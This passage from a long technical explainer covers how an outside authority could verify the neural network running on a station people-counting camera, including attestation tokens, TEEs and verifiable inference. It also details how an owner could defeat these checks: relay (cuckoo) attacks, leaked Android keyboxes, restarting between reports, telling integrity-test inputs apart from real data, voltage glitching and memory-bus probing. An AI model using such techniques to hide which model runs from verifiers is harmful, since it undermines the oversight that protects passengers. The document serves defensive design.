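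4. Compare the nonce with the one sent. A different number points to an old report that someone has replayed.
5. Check the state of the chip. With the debugging port open, the company could alter the memory after the measurements were complete, so even correct hashes would mean little.
6. Recompute the register from the log. The four measurements should give 413, and any other result means that the log is damaged or that someone has edited it.
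7. Compare each measurement with its reference value. If the log ends in 902 and the register holds 969, the camera has loaded different weights. The cause may be harmless, such as an update that the authority has not yet processed.
8. Check the versions. An old release can match its reference values perfectly and still contain a known flaw.

The company can also stop a report from arriving by unplugging the network cable. The IETF's scheme treats a device as non-compliant until a valid result shows that it complies, so a missing report counts as a failure. An authority would still have to decide how many missed replies to attribute to a bad connection, and the more it allows, the longer the device can go unchecked.

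### What a valid signature proves

A correct signature and nonce show only that a holder of this key reported these hashes after the verifier sent the nonce.

The camera that holds the key may be somewhere other than above the platform, or the company may have copied the key to a computer. The hashes are only as reliable as the software that supplied them because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a TPM does not collect measurements itself.

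A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements it covers may be old. If the camera last restarted forty days ago, its reply to today's nonce contains hashes from that restart. The hashes would be the same even if someone had broken into the running system on the second day. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that stored values are still correct when it signs them. A camera could do this by measuring its weights again for every request, which would take extra time.

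The company could also hide unapproved software by restarting the camera between two reports. It might run face recognition from nine to five, then restart into the approved software before the evening check. The evening's measurements would be correct because the register resets at every restart. To make restarts visible, a TPM includes a count of them in what it signs, and Arm's token format includes a random number that the device generates at each start. A verifier who keeps the previous report can see that the camera has restarted, but not what it ran in the meantime.

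### Standard tokens

The IETF published its format for such reports, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), in 2025 as RFC 9711. A token is a signed list of claims, such as a nonce, a hardware model or a software version, each with a label and a value. Small devices usually encode it in a compact binary form. Standard labels let one verifier read reports from many manufacturers, and a profile can add claims for a particular use.

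Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) has a profile of this kind for small processors. A PSA token identifies the individual device and the design of its root of trust, and shows whether the chip is in its secured state or open for debugging. For each software component, it contains a hash, a version and a signer ID, which is the hash of the public key that verified the component. At the station, the signer ID would help distinguish a manufacturer's release from a package the railway company had signed itself.

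Neither standard reserves a place for a neural network. A PSA token covers the weights only if they are part of a component that the boot chain measures, for example when the manufacturer compiles them into the firmware. It would not reveal a swapped model on a camera like the Wyze V3, which downloads its model separately.

### Adding the model to the report

*Secure TinyML on Edge Devices* (2024) proposes a second token for the model and describes a working prototype on an STM32H573I board, which has a 250-megahertz Arm processor, 2 megabytes of flash memory and 640 kilobytes of working memory. The prototype's models were used to detect abnormal machine sounds and took up between 58 and 1,068 kilobytes, much less than many vision models.

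The chip first produces a platform token, called a PSA token, and signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer. It then produces a model token, signed with a key from the device's manufacturer or another party. The model token contains a hash of the platform token, so nobody can pair an uncompromised device's platform token with another device's model token. The model token also has fields for the model's name, version, publisher, training data, accuracy and layers.

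The overhead was small and would hardly affect a camera that reports once an hour. The PSA token took 547 bytes and about 15.2 milliseconds, and linking the tokens took 1.8 milliseconds. With the general model claims, the pair came to 1,084 bytes and 27.8 milliseconds. A full description of the network's layers made the model token much longer, at 9,468 bytes with text labels or 4,218 with numeric ones. In the slowest cases, attestation took up to about six times as long as one run of the model, which took 15 to 20 milliseconds.

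But the figure of 27.8 milliseconds applies when the chip repeats a model hash stored during manufacture. That may be adequate against a stranger who tampers with messages. It wouldn't work at the station, because the stored hash stays the same whichever weights the railway company loads. The prototype can also hash the model afresh, and only this slower mode helps against an owner who changes the model.

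Several other details matter when the owner is the adversary:

- The developers prepare most of the token in advance. While running, the device fills in only the model's hash, the hash of a public key and the signature. The accuracy and the training data are statements by the developer, which the chip signs without checking.
- The model runs in the ordinary part of the processor and reaches the protected part for hashing through a shared buffer, in pieces of 12 kilobytes. An altered application could hand over the approved model and run another one. The PSA token should reveal a change to the application made before start-up, which is why the verifier needs both tokens, but not a takeover of the running program.
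- The fresh hash covers the weights followed by a nonce. A verifier therefore needs the weights themselves, and a passengers' association that knows only their published hash could not check the result. The order is also unfortunate. SHA-256 works through a file from front to back, so software that had saved the intermediate result could add any new nonce without still having the model. With the nonce in front, it would have to read all the weights each time.

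Other proposals would standardise the labels. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) defines claims for a hash of the weights and architecture, a hash of the rules on permitted inputs, and how long the system keeps data. The profile is for software agents, but a people counter could use several of these claims. A device with more than one network can describe each in a nested part of the token. These parts cover only the networks that the software declares, so an authority would have to rely on the measured loader to block any others. The document is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, and this version was due to expire in August 2026.

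*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another individual draft, is written for cloud servers, but it usefully sorts such claims by how a verifier can check them. Some, such as a model's name, rest only on the signer's word. An outsider can compare others with something they already hold, such as a reference hash. A third group means something only after the verifier has checked separate evidence about the hardware. Tsyrulnikov puts the model hash in the second group and adds that it does not prove that the device loaded or ran the model. To establish that, the verifier has to examine the measured software that loads the model.

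Cameras that run Linux can already include separate model files in the record. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash files when programs open them and add the hashes to a TPM register. A policy determines which files it measures, and the usual policies mainly cover programs and system files. If the approved operating system contained a fixed policy that included the model folder, a swapped model would appear in the next report without any new standard.

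Hashing every weight of a very large model takes a long time. *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested a shortcut on language models that run on small devices. The verifier sends a secret random seed to the device's trusted execution environment, the isolated part of its processor. The environment uses the seed to temporarily alter some of the weights, the device runs the model once on a random input, and the environment hashes the final activity and output. The verifier does the same with its own copy and compares the two hashes. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the altered model is different every time. The method was up to 127 times faster than hashing the whole model.

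The faster test is less certain. In trials on RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, it detected a flip of the most significant bit in one randomly chosen weight only about 70 per cent of the time, and detection reached 100 per cent at seven flipped bits. Replacing a people counter with a face-recognition network would change far more than seven bits. The larger problem is that passing the test shows only that the device had access to an intact copy of the approved model when it answered. The railway company could keep such a copy for the tests and use another model the rest of the day, unless the measured software prevented it.

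### When an honest camera answers for another

The company may be able to pass all eight checks without falsifying anything. It can put the approved camera in a cupboard, hang a second camera above the platform and forward the verifier's messages to the approved camera, which reports its own software correctly. The security researcher Bryan Parno described this problem for TPMs in 2008 and called it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. In his version, malicious software on a user's computer forwarded the verifier's messages to a TPM in a machine that the attacker controlled.

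Parno's suggested remedies included a barcode on the computer's case encoding the TPM's identity, and a port wired directly to the TPM. Both help a user who has the right machine in front of them and wants to check that its own TPM is responding. They help less at the station, where the company owns the case and can move the barcode or extend the wire. If each camera's key is registered, only the device holding that key can respond in another's place, but the company owns that device too.

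A short detour would be hard to detect by timing the answer, because it adds so little to the time needed to compute the answer. The STM32 prototype needed 27.8 milliseconds for its two tokens, long enough for light to travel to a point more than 4,000 kilometres away and back. A cable to a cupboard thirty metres away adds less than a microsecond, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in processor and network timing.

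Distance bounding, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed in 1993, separates the timed exchange from the slow cryptography. The device first commits to a series of secret bits. The verifier then sends random bits one at a time, and the device immediately answers each one by combining it with its next secret bit. Afterwards the device signs the whole exchange. A device that relays the bits answers too late and would have to guess to answer in time. Each guess has an even chance of being wrong, so the chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million.

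The rounds have to be very fast, because each microsecond of uncertainty corresponds to 150 metres. Ultra-wideband radio, which some phones and car keys use, can measure distances to within a few tens of centimetres. An inspector with a suitable device could stand under the camera and establish that the key was within three metres. The camera would need the same type of radio, closely connected to the chip that holds the key, and surveillance cameras don't normally have one.

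Even then, the company could hide the approved circuit board inside the second camera's housing. To prevent this, the key has to depend on the housing. Payment terminals, for example, surround their sensitive parts with a fine wire mesh and erase their keys if someone cuts it. Researchers have also built envelopes whose electrical properties generate the key, so drilling a hole destroys the key and no battery is needed. A camera could use either method if the protected space included the image sensor as well as the processor. The camera would cost more and be harder to repair, and the company could still mount another one beside it.

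### The leaked Android keys

An owner can also borrow an unmodified device's key instead of the device itself. Android phone owners have probably done this on the largest scale so far. A phone with Google's services can produce a signed statement of whether its boot loader is locked and which version of the system it started. Banking apps and games use these statements, usually through Google's Play Integrity service, to block phones whose owners have modified the system.

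For years, manufacturers installed the signing keys in the factory from files called keyboxes. To prevent apps from using the keys to track people, Google's rules allowed manufacturers to put one key into a batch of about 100,000 phones. Some of these files leaked. Free tools that became popular around 2024 intercept an app's request on a modified phone and use a leaked key to sign a reply stating that the phone is locked and unmodified. The signature is genuine and the certificate leads back to Google. The user needs control of their own phone and a working keybox, but no laboratory equipment.

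Google publishes a list of revoked keys, and its own service rejects them. This works until someone finds another keybox. Revoking a shared key also affects every phone in the batch, including those of honest owners. The list doesn't help app developers who check certificates without consulting it.

The more lasting response is to stop distributing private keys. With remote key provisioning, which was optional in Android 12 and is required for phones that launched with Android 13 or later, each phone generates its own key pair in hardware and the factory records only the public key. The phone later obtains short-lived certificates from Google's servers. The factory has no file of private keys that could leak, and Google can stop issuing certificates to a single compromised phone. In May 2025 Google also made Play Integrity rely more on hardware evidence on Android 13 and later. In early 2026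 it began moving remotely provisioned phones to a new root certificate, while phones with factory keys stayed on the old one.

Older phones remain the weak point because, as long as an app accepts them, a leaked factory key that nobody has revoked can make a modified phone look unmodified. A camera authority could reduce this risk by requiring a separate key for each camera from the start. The privacy reason for sharing keys does not apply to a camera on a station wall, which should be identifiable. Separate keys would also limit the damage to one camera if an attacker extracted a key, whether by fault injection or by tapping the connection between processor and memory.

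### What manufacturers offer

Camera makers have adopted several parts of this system, mainly to protect their customers from outsiders. Axis, a Swedish manufacturer, groups these functions under the name Edge Vault. Its cameras start only a signed operating system, keep their keys in protected hardware and carry a factory certificate that lets a network recognise a genuine Axis device. Many can also sign their video, so a court or an insurer can check that a recording comes from a particular camera and that nobody has edited it. These functions let others check that the device is genuine, but they do not give an outside verifier a list of hashes for the software that analysed the picture.

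Hanwha Vision's cameras, built on the company's own Wisenet chips, similarly have secure boot, signed firmware and device certificates. Cameras sold under the Bosch name keep their keys in a secure chip and accept only signed firmware. Their software sealing function raises an alarm when someone changes a sealed configuration. This is closer to what an authority would want, but the alarm goes to whoever administers the camera, which at the station is the railway company.

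All three makers have sold cameras that accept additional applications, which can include their own neural networks. On Axis cameras, an administrator can allow or block unsigned applications in the settings. Secure boot therefore does not limit these cameras to counting people.

Edge modules, the small computers that other companies build into cameras, have more of the necessary parts. Nvidia's documentation for the Jetson Orin describes a firmware TPM that runs in the isolated part of the processor and can store boot measurements and sign them for a verifier. The camera maker has to set up the certificates. The measurements cover the start-up software, and they include a model stored in an ordinary Linux folder only if the camera maker adds a further step, such as the kernel's file measurement. For smaller chips, *Secure TinyML on Edge Devices* lists protected software from STMicroelectronics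 and Silicon Labs that produces PSA tokens signed with hardware-specific keys. These tokens also cover the model only if the developer has included it in the measured firmware.

A manufacturer could therefore use parts already on sale to build a people counter that reports its weights to an outside verifier. The standard security functions of ready-made cameras from Axis, Hanwha and Bosch cover only the device's identity, its firmware and the integrity of its recordings, so an authority that wanted a report on the model would have to make it a condition of approval.

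## Running the model in an isolated part of the chip

Even with all of these parts, a camera's report would cover only the software loaded at start-up, so the report would not change if the railway company later broke into the running system and replaced the model in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes this attack harder. The hardware reserves memory that the main operating system can neither read nor write, and the inference program runs there with its weights. As long as this isolation holds, the company cannot change the model even if it takes full control of Linux, so the start-up measurement stays accurate.

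The TEE keeps the rest of the camera from interfering with the approved model, but it does not limit what the rest of the camera does. The company could run the people counter undisturbed in its TEE and run face recognition on the same images under Linux. Chipmakers developed TEEs largely to protect keys, payments and films on devices whose owners might want to copy them, and much of the research on protecting AI models has a similar purpose. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found that about half of the defences dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. The people counter's weights don't need to be secret, but the TEE at the station has to guarantee that nobody has altered them and that the count comes from them.

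### TrustZone on camera processors

Many cameras that run Linux have Arm processors, and their usual TEE is TrustZone, which Arm introduced in 2004. The processor is always in one of two states, the normal world or the secure world. The hardware marks each memory access with the state it came from and blocks any access from the normal world to secure memory. Linux runs in the normal world, while the secure world contains a small trusted operating system, such as the open-source OP-TEE, and a few programs called trusted applications. Highly privileged firmware called the secure monitor switches the processor between the two worlds.

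To count people this way, Linux would place a frame in shared memory and call the monitor, which switches the processor to the secure world. A trusted application would run the network on the frame, write the count to shared memory and return control to Linux. The secure world can read normal memory, but Linux has no access to the weights.

A model small enough for a people counter would fit into 64 MiB of secure memory, although a larger detector might not. *GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) puts OP-TEE's secure memory at 16 to 64 MiB and concludes that whole models do not fit. However, the image-recognition network it tested, a version of MobileNet, takes 16 megabytes, and the network's first layer produces 112 × 112 × 32 intermediate numbers, or about 1.6 megabytes at four bytes each. The manufacturer sets the division of memory when it builds the firmware, so it could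 also reserve more secure memory and leave less for Linux.

Trusted applications depend on the trusted operating system, which controls their memory. Siby and colleagues cite a count of 110,000 lines of code for one such system and another 100,000 for its monitor. They also complain that manufacturers restrict who may install trusted applications. This restriction benefits an approving authority because the railway company cannot add its own.

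TrustZone controls access to memory by address, while Intel's SGX, a TEE for PCs and servers, encrypts what the processor writes to its memory chips (Zobaed and Salehi, 2023, *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning*). Because TrustZone itself does not encrypt data, the secure world's data is readable in the camera's memory chip unless the chipmaker has added encryption.

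### TrustZone-M on microcontrollers

Simple counters with low-resolution or thermal sensors can use a microcontroller, which combines processor and memory on one small chip. TrustZone-M, Arm's version of TrustZone for these chips, has no monitor. Ordinary software enters the secure part through fixed entry points, and the switch takes only a few processor cycles.

The secure part often has only tens of kilobytes of working memory, which is enough for keys, hashes and signatures but not for most vision networks. The STM32 prototype described above therefore ran its model in the ordinary part of the chip and passed it to the secure part only for hashing. A secure timer could repeat the hash at times the ordinary software can't predict, which would make it risky for the company to replace the weights after start-up. Even repeated hashing would not prove that the program uses the hashed weights.

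### Realms

Arm's newer design, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), adds two more worlds, one for isolated virtual machines called realms and one for the monitor. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) describes how the hardware keeps a table that assigns every page of memory to one of the four worlds and checks each access against it. Only the monitor can change the table. It can move pages between worlds while the device is running, so a realm can use as much memory as the device has free.

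The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, runs in the normal world. It decides when a realm runs and how much memory it gets, but cannot read what is inside the realm. A small piece of firmware called the Realm Management Monitor carries out the hypervisor's valid requests and rejects improper ones. The hypervisor can still deny a realm processor time or memory, or never start it, so CCA does not protect against a camera that stops counting.

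According to *Sharing is caring* (2026), a realm's attestation report contains a hash of its initial code, data and configuration, and further measurements that can be extended later, much like a TPM register. One of the two must cover the model's weights. If the realm receives the weights after it starts, its software must add their hash to the later measurements before using the weights, and the verifier must be able to tell from the initial hash that the software does this.

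A realm can contain a lot of code. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) gives at least 26 million lines for the operating system inside a realm, plus half a million for the monitor and 33,000 for the management firmware. If the realm ran standard Linux, the company would have to search about as much code for flaws as before. However, a people counter needs few of Linux's functions. *More Granular, Less Trust* also lists RContainer, a research design that uses CCA's memory checks to isolate containers and needs an operating system of about 5,000 lines.

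Realms appeal to developers because anyone who controls the hypervisor can start another one, but this creates a problem for the authority. The railway company could run the approved model in one realm and face recognition in a second, and even the camera's own Linux could not inspect the second realm's contents. The first realm's report would be correct but would not cover the second. To prevent this, the boot chain has to measure a hypervisor that starts only approved realms.

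*DICE-anchored Realms on Arm CCA* (Ferro, Sisinni and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending DICE to realms, so that each realm's key depends on the hashes of the monitor, the management firmware and the realm itself. The approved counter could then identify itself just by signing its messages.

### How GuaranTEE delivers a model

GuaranTEE, the system that Siby and colleagues designed, uses a realm to run a company's model on a customer's device. It involves the model's provider, the device and a trusted party that checks and publishes realm images. A run has eight steps:

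1. An ordinary program on the device downloads a realm image, which contains a Linux system and the inference software but no model.
2. The hypervisor asks the management firmware to create the realm. The firmware copies the image into protected memory and measures it. Once the realm is active, the hypervisor can add nothing more.
3. The realm starts and opens an encrypted connection to the provider.
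4. The provider requests an attestation report, which has one part about the chip and its firmware and another about the realm.
5. If the report is satisfactory, the provider sends the model.
6. The realm signals that it is ready.
7. It reads an image from normal memory, runs the model and writes the result back to normal memory.
8. It checks for updates from time to time, and the provider can demand a new report before sending one.

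An approving authority could take the provider's place and release the people counter only to cameras with an approved realm image. Step 7 is the weak point for the station. Siby and colleagues note that neither inputs nor outputs are protected, so the company could falsify the count while running the genuine model, either by feeding the realm a recording of an empty platform or by replacing the number it returns.

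To measure the overhead, the team ran the MobileNet network on 40 images, five times. Each image took 361.6 million instructions in a realm and 222.2 million in an ordinary virtual machine. The paper's summary gives the overhead as 1.7 times, while the ratio of these counts is about 1.63. The ordinary machine's count had a standard deviation of 46.5 million, so the difference hardly matters. Most of the extra instructions came from switching between worlds. Starting a realm took about 27 times as many instructions as starting the ordinary machine with a 98-megabyte image, and 37.5 times as many with a 139-megabyte image, so a small image saves much time at start-up.

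These numbers come from Arm's simulator, which counts instructions correctly but does not reproduce their timing. The simulator also lacked the security hardware needed to sign the report about the chip, so the team could not implement attestation, the part a camera authority would care about most.

A processor that completes a billion instructions a second would need about 0.4 seconds to run MobileNet on one image, ignoring memory delays. A people counter would probably need a heavier network, but the station camera reports only once a minute, so it could run the whole model on the main processor inside a TEE, without using the neural accelerator.

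### CCA chips in servers

When Siby and colleagues published their work in April 2024, nobody could buy a chip with CCA. Researchers still lacked one at the end of 2025, when *CAEC* (2025) used the simulator to check that its design worked and an ordinary Arm board to estimate its speed. *RealmEye* (August 2026) stated that no commercial CCA hardware was available and proposed OpenCCA for getting realistic timings. OpenCCA is software that imitates realms on boards such as those with the Rockchip RK3588, but it does not provide the security of real realms.

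That statement seems to conflict with Microsoft's description of its Cobalt 200 server processor, which lists CCA among the chip's features. Microsoft's *New Azure Cobalt 200 VMs deliver 50% performance improvement* (2026) announced an early-access preview of virtual machines on the chip, and Nori's *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud* (2026) reported in November that they had become available. The accounts may be compatible, since a cloud company can install a chip with CCA without letting customers create realms on it. Arm describes a second server chip, Fujitsu's MONAKA, whose CCA software Fujitsu developed on emulators before the hardware was ready. In July 2026, Mordaunt described the work of adding CCA to the Linux kernel and its hypervisor as still under way.

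CCA has therefore reached server processors first. An authority that writes requirements for station cameras now would have to base them on TrustZone.

### The accelerator outside the isolated part

A camera that counts people by tracking them across a line has to process several frames a second, which usually requires its neural accelerator. The software that runs a model assigns each operation to the main processor or an accelerator, as *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes for phones. The accelerator reads weights and images directly from memory. If the weights are in normal memory, the company can change them after the TEE has checked them.

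The neatest solution is to give the accelerator to the secure world. The chip has to mark the accelerator's memory accesses as secure, and the accelerator's driver has to move into the trusted operating system, which makes that system larger. The benefit is that Linux can no longer use the accelerator. A company that wanted to run face recognition alongside the approved model would have to run it on the main processor, which would slow it down but not necessarily stop it.

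CCA has a more general mechanism, which Mordaunt explains lets a realm take over a device after accepting the measurements and certificates the device presents. The mechanism relies on protocols for PCIe, the connection used for graphics cards and other plug-in devices, so it suits servers better than the accelerator inside a camera chip. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that a realm's protection does not automatically cover the memory of a separate graphics processor, and that research prototypes such as ACAI have added support for accelerators.

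### Splitting the model

Many researchers have instead left the accelerator untrusted. They keep a few sensitive operations in the TEE and run the large multiplications on the accelerator, in unprotected memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the common pattern, in which the TEE masks the data, sends it to the accelerator and unmasks the result.

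Suppose the model must multiply an input of 5 by a weight of 3. The TEE adds a secret mask of 20 to the input and sends 25 to the accelerator, which multiplies it by 3 and returns 75. The TEE then subtracts 60, the mask times the weight, to get 15, so the accelerator never receives the original input. Other schemes similarly scramble the weights, so that a copy is useless without a key held in the TEE.

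If the company changes the weight to 4, the accelerator returns 100, and the TEE subtracts 60 and continues with 40. Masking hides the numbers but does not let the TEE detect that they are wrong. This split therefore protects a manufacturer against copying but gives the station's passengers very little assurance about which model is running.

Soter, a system published in 2022 for neural networks on edge devices, adds an integrity check. During set-up, the TEE stores ten test inputs and their correct answers. For each run, it combines the ten inputs in random proportions into a new test and mixes this with the real data. Because the operation is linear, the correct answer to the new test is the same combination of the ten stored answers, which the TEE can calculate with little computation. If the accelerator's answer differs, the TEE stops. A compromised accelerator is not supposed to be able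 to distinguish the tests from the real data.

Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can tell the tests from real data. The tests look random, but each is a mixture of the same ten stored inputs. With only two stored inputs in three-dimensional space, every test would lie on one plane, where real data would almost never fall. Real networks work with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and ten inputs span only a small part of that space. An attacker who records enough batches can work out that part from what the batches have in common, recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

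The attack works even if the TEE is perfect. It requires control of the rest of the device, which the railway company has, but no equipment. It also works against TSQP, a later system with the same check, and a related attack on a different scheme recovered the secrets of one layer of the language model LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. Saini and colleagues tested language models, but the check relies on linear operations that vision networks also use, so a camera would probably be no safer. Using new test inputs for every run would remove the weakness, but the TEE would then have to calculate each answer itself, which the design is meant to avoid.

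There is a better check. Rūsiņš Freivalds described it in the 1970s, and Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh used it in 2018 in a system called Slalom. Say the accelerator claims that *y* is the product of the weight matrix *W* and the input *x*. The TEE holds a secret random vector *r* and has calculated *rW* in advance. It then checks whether

*r* · *y* = (*rW*) · *x*

For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime number *p*, a wrong *y* has a 1 in *p* chance of passing. The vector *r* never leaves the TEE, so the company cannot collect and analyse the tests.

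Such a check gives the TEE strong evidence that the accelerator used the approved weights for this frame. The accelerator could still process the same frame a second time with the weights of a face-recognition network.

### Sending the frames to an attested server

A manufacturer could also keep the camera simple and run the model on a server with a TEE. Brossard, Bryant and colleagues demonstrated this in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection with Veracruz* with a home camera called Ucam, which encrypts its video clips before storing them in Amazon's cloud. A published policy file lists the hash of the detection program, who supplies the video and who receives the result. The user's app checks an attestation report from an isolated environment on an Amazon server before sending the video key to that environment. Only the isolated environment decrypts the clip, and the user receives the list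 of detected objects.

Servers avoid several of the limits described above. They have plenty of protected memory, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* mentions that AMD's encrypted virtual machines already work with the Nvidia H100, a graphics processor with its own TEE. An authority can also update or withdraw a model in one place.

But the demonstration is meant to protect the camera's owner and gives them the key. At the station, the owner is the adversary, so the camera would have to create the key itself and release it only to a server that proves it is running the approved model. Somebody would have to verify the camera software that does this. The images would also leave the building. A video stream of 4 megabits a second adds up to 43 gigabytes a day, although a counter that reports once a minute could send just 1,440 still pictures. The verifier in this demonstration also has to trust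 Amazon, whose software produces the attestation report.

### Faults in TrustZone software

An owner who controls Linux can send any request to the secure world, including malformed ones. If the trusted operating system or one of its applications mishandles such a request, the owner may be able to run code in the secure world. The attack requires skill or a published exploit, but no equipment.

Most of the evidence comes from phones, which researchers have studied closely. In 2016 Gal Beniamini combined two flaws in software for Qualcomm's phone chips and extracted the key that Android used to protect the phone's encrypted storage. Qualcomm had already fixed both flaws, but a fix helps only if the device rejects the old version. In 2024 Marcel Busch and colleagues examined 35,541 trusted applications from the firmware of five large phone makers and found that protection against old versions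 was often ineffective. They broke into the TEEs of two fully updated phones using outdated applications that still had valid signatures.

The same could happen on a camera with TrustZone. A camera needs fewer trusted applications than a phone, so it has fewer places for such flaws, but its software gets less scrutiny and the railway company decides when to install updates. If the company gained access to the secure world, it could replace the model there and might be able to use or copy the attestation key. The verifier therefore has to require current versions of both the trusted applications and the main system.

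The secure world's trusted operating system also starts from the boot chain, so a faulty boot ROM or a successful voltage fault lets the owner load their own instead. Bittner and colleagues used a voltage fault to gain the highest privilege level on the Tegra X2, where TrustZone offers no protection.

### Voltage faults against TrustZone-M

A microcontroller sets up the boundary between the secure and non-secure worlds at every start by writing to certain registers, and an attacker who injects a fault at the right moment can prevent this. Some manufacturers therefore store the setting twice and compare the copies, assuming that an attacker cannot place several precise faults in a row.

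Marvin Saß, Richard Mitev and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi of the Technical University of Darmstadt tested this assumption in 2023. Their device, µ-Glitch, produces a series of coordinated voltage faults. They tried it on four commercial chips with TrustZone-M, two of which had additional countermeasures against fault injection. Finding the right timing and producing four consecutive faults took about one day on average. The attacker needs the circuit board on a bench and access to the chip's power supply.

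A counter that uses such a chip is fully exposed to this attack because the railway company physically holds the device. Software cannot fix a weakness in how a chip responds to its power supply, but it can add checks so that an attacker must cause more faults. The company cannot simply tap the wires between memory and processor, though, because both are on the same chip.

### Attacks on server memory

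In larger computers, the memory is separate from the processor, and Intel's and AMD's TEEs encrypt data before sending it to memory. Intel offers SGX for single programs and TDX for virtual machines, and AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. Between late 2024 and late 2025, academic teams published four inexpensive attacks on this memory encryption. Groups that included KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed BadRAM and Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University led the work on WireTap and TEE.fail.

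| Attack | Equipment | Access | Result | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | About $10 | Changing the data chip on a memory module | False attestation on AMD SEV-SNP | AMD released firmware that checks the memory at start-up |
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | About $50 | A circuit between a DDR4 module and its socket | Reading and writing SGX memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP | No repair; physical attack outside the threat model |
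| WireTap (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | A probe on the DDR4 memory connection | Extraction of an SGX attestation key | No repair; physical attack outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | A probe on the DDR5 memory connection | Extraction of keys from Intel and AMD TEEs; false attestation for Nvidia graphics processors | No repair; physical attack outside the threat model |

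The first two attacks redirect memory accesses. A BadRAM module reports a larger capacity than it has, so two addresses refer to the same memory location and the attacker can reach protected data through the second address. Battering RAM behaves normally during start-up and redirects accesses only later, which defeats the check that AMD introduced against BadRAM.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a trade-off in memory encryption. Early versions of SGX kept a counter for each piece of memory, so the same data was encrypted differently each time the processor wrote it. The counters took up space and limited the protected memory to at most a few hundred megabytes. Newer server processors protect far more memory but omit the counters, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can recognise repeated values and, with enough care, work out a secret key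 from them.

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but they do not promise that their products will resist attacks on the memory connection, and they expect customers to restrict physical access to the machines. That is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but it does not help when the potential attacker owns the building.

Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, disclosed StackWarp, an attack that lets someone who controls the host software manipulate a program inside an AMD encrypted virtual machine. AMD released processor updates to counter it, and a verifier can require proof that the server has installed them.

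### What the railway company could use

The original BadRAM attack largely does not apply to a typical camera, because it changes a small data chip found on plug-in memory modules. Cameras usually have their memory soldered to the board, and its size is recorded in the boot loader, which secure boot protects.

The other three attacks need a memory socket, where a circuit can be inserted between the module and the board. To do the same with a camera, the company would have to unsolder the memory chip and connect an adapter without disturbing very fast signals. That is harder than reading a flash chip, but a specialist laboratory could do it. On a camera with plain TrustZone, the company would then find the secure world's data unencrypted, so it would not need the methods WireTap and TEE.fail use to get around memory encryption. A manufacturer can limit the damage by keeping the attestation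 key in the processor's internal memory at all times. The weights would still pass over the exposed connection, where a more elaborate circuit might replace them.

CCA would improve on this because it encrypts realm memory. Ferro and colleagues expect the encryption to stop an attacker who only listens to the connection. They describe edge devices as physically accessible but assume the attacker has no equipment for probing the connection. That assumption does not fit a railway company with a repair workshop. No one has yet published a physical attack test on a commercial CCA chip.

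For most cameras, the company would start with cheaper methods, such as exploiting a flaw in the trusted software, loading an old version that has a valid signature, or causing a voltage fault during start-up. The memory attacks matter much more if the camera sends its frames to a server. If that server is in the company's own basement, the company can use every physical attack in the table, except BadRAM where firmware blocks it.

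Renting a server from a cloud provider removes the company's access to that machine, but the company could still use a key extracted from any machine of the same type to sign a false report that the approved model is running in a genuine TEE. The camera would then send its video key to an ordinary computer. To prevent this, the verifier would have to accept reports only from individually registered machines whose location the cloud provider confirms.

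## Proving that a given result came from the approved model

The railway company could run face recognition between two reports and restore the approved software in time for the second. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. The reports also don't prove that the approved people counter produced the numbers, since it can sit idle while another program makes them up.

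### Checking more often

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of electricity meters reprogrammed between daily checks to report false readings. Checking at unpredictable times doesn't help if the verifier's request arrives over the network, because the altered software can erase itself before the check begins.

The device could instead check itself at short intervals. To catch every intrusion, it would have to start a new check before the fastest intruder could get in, do its work and leave. On the small 8-megahertz chip that the team studied, checking 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second. If an intruder needs a million cycles, the chip can do at most a million cycles of useful work between checks:

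share of time left for useful work = 1 / (1 + 3.6) ≈ 22 per cent

The chip would spend most of its time checking itself, and a faster intruder would make this worse.

The station camera is an easier case, because following fare dodgers takes hours of face recognition. If the company ran face recognition for eight hours a day and the camera checked itself at ten random times, all ten checks would miss it on fewer than 2 per cent of days. But this works only if the company cannot predict or delay the checks, so a timer in the secure part of the chip has to start them.

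### Logging every change

De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy called RATA, for Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance. It adds a small circuit to the processor that detects writes to program memory, the memory from which a microcontroller runs code. The circuit records the time of each write where no software can alter it, and every attestation report includes that time. The verifier compares it with the time of the last authorised update.

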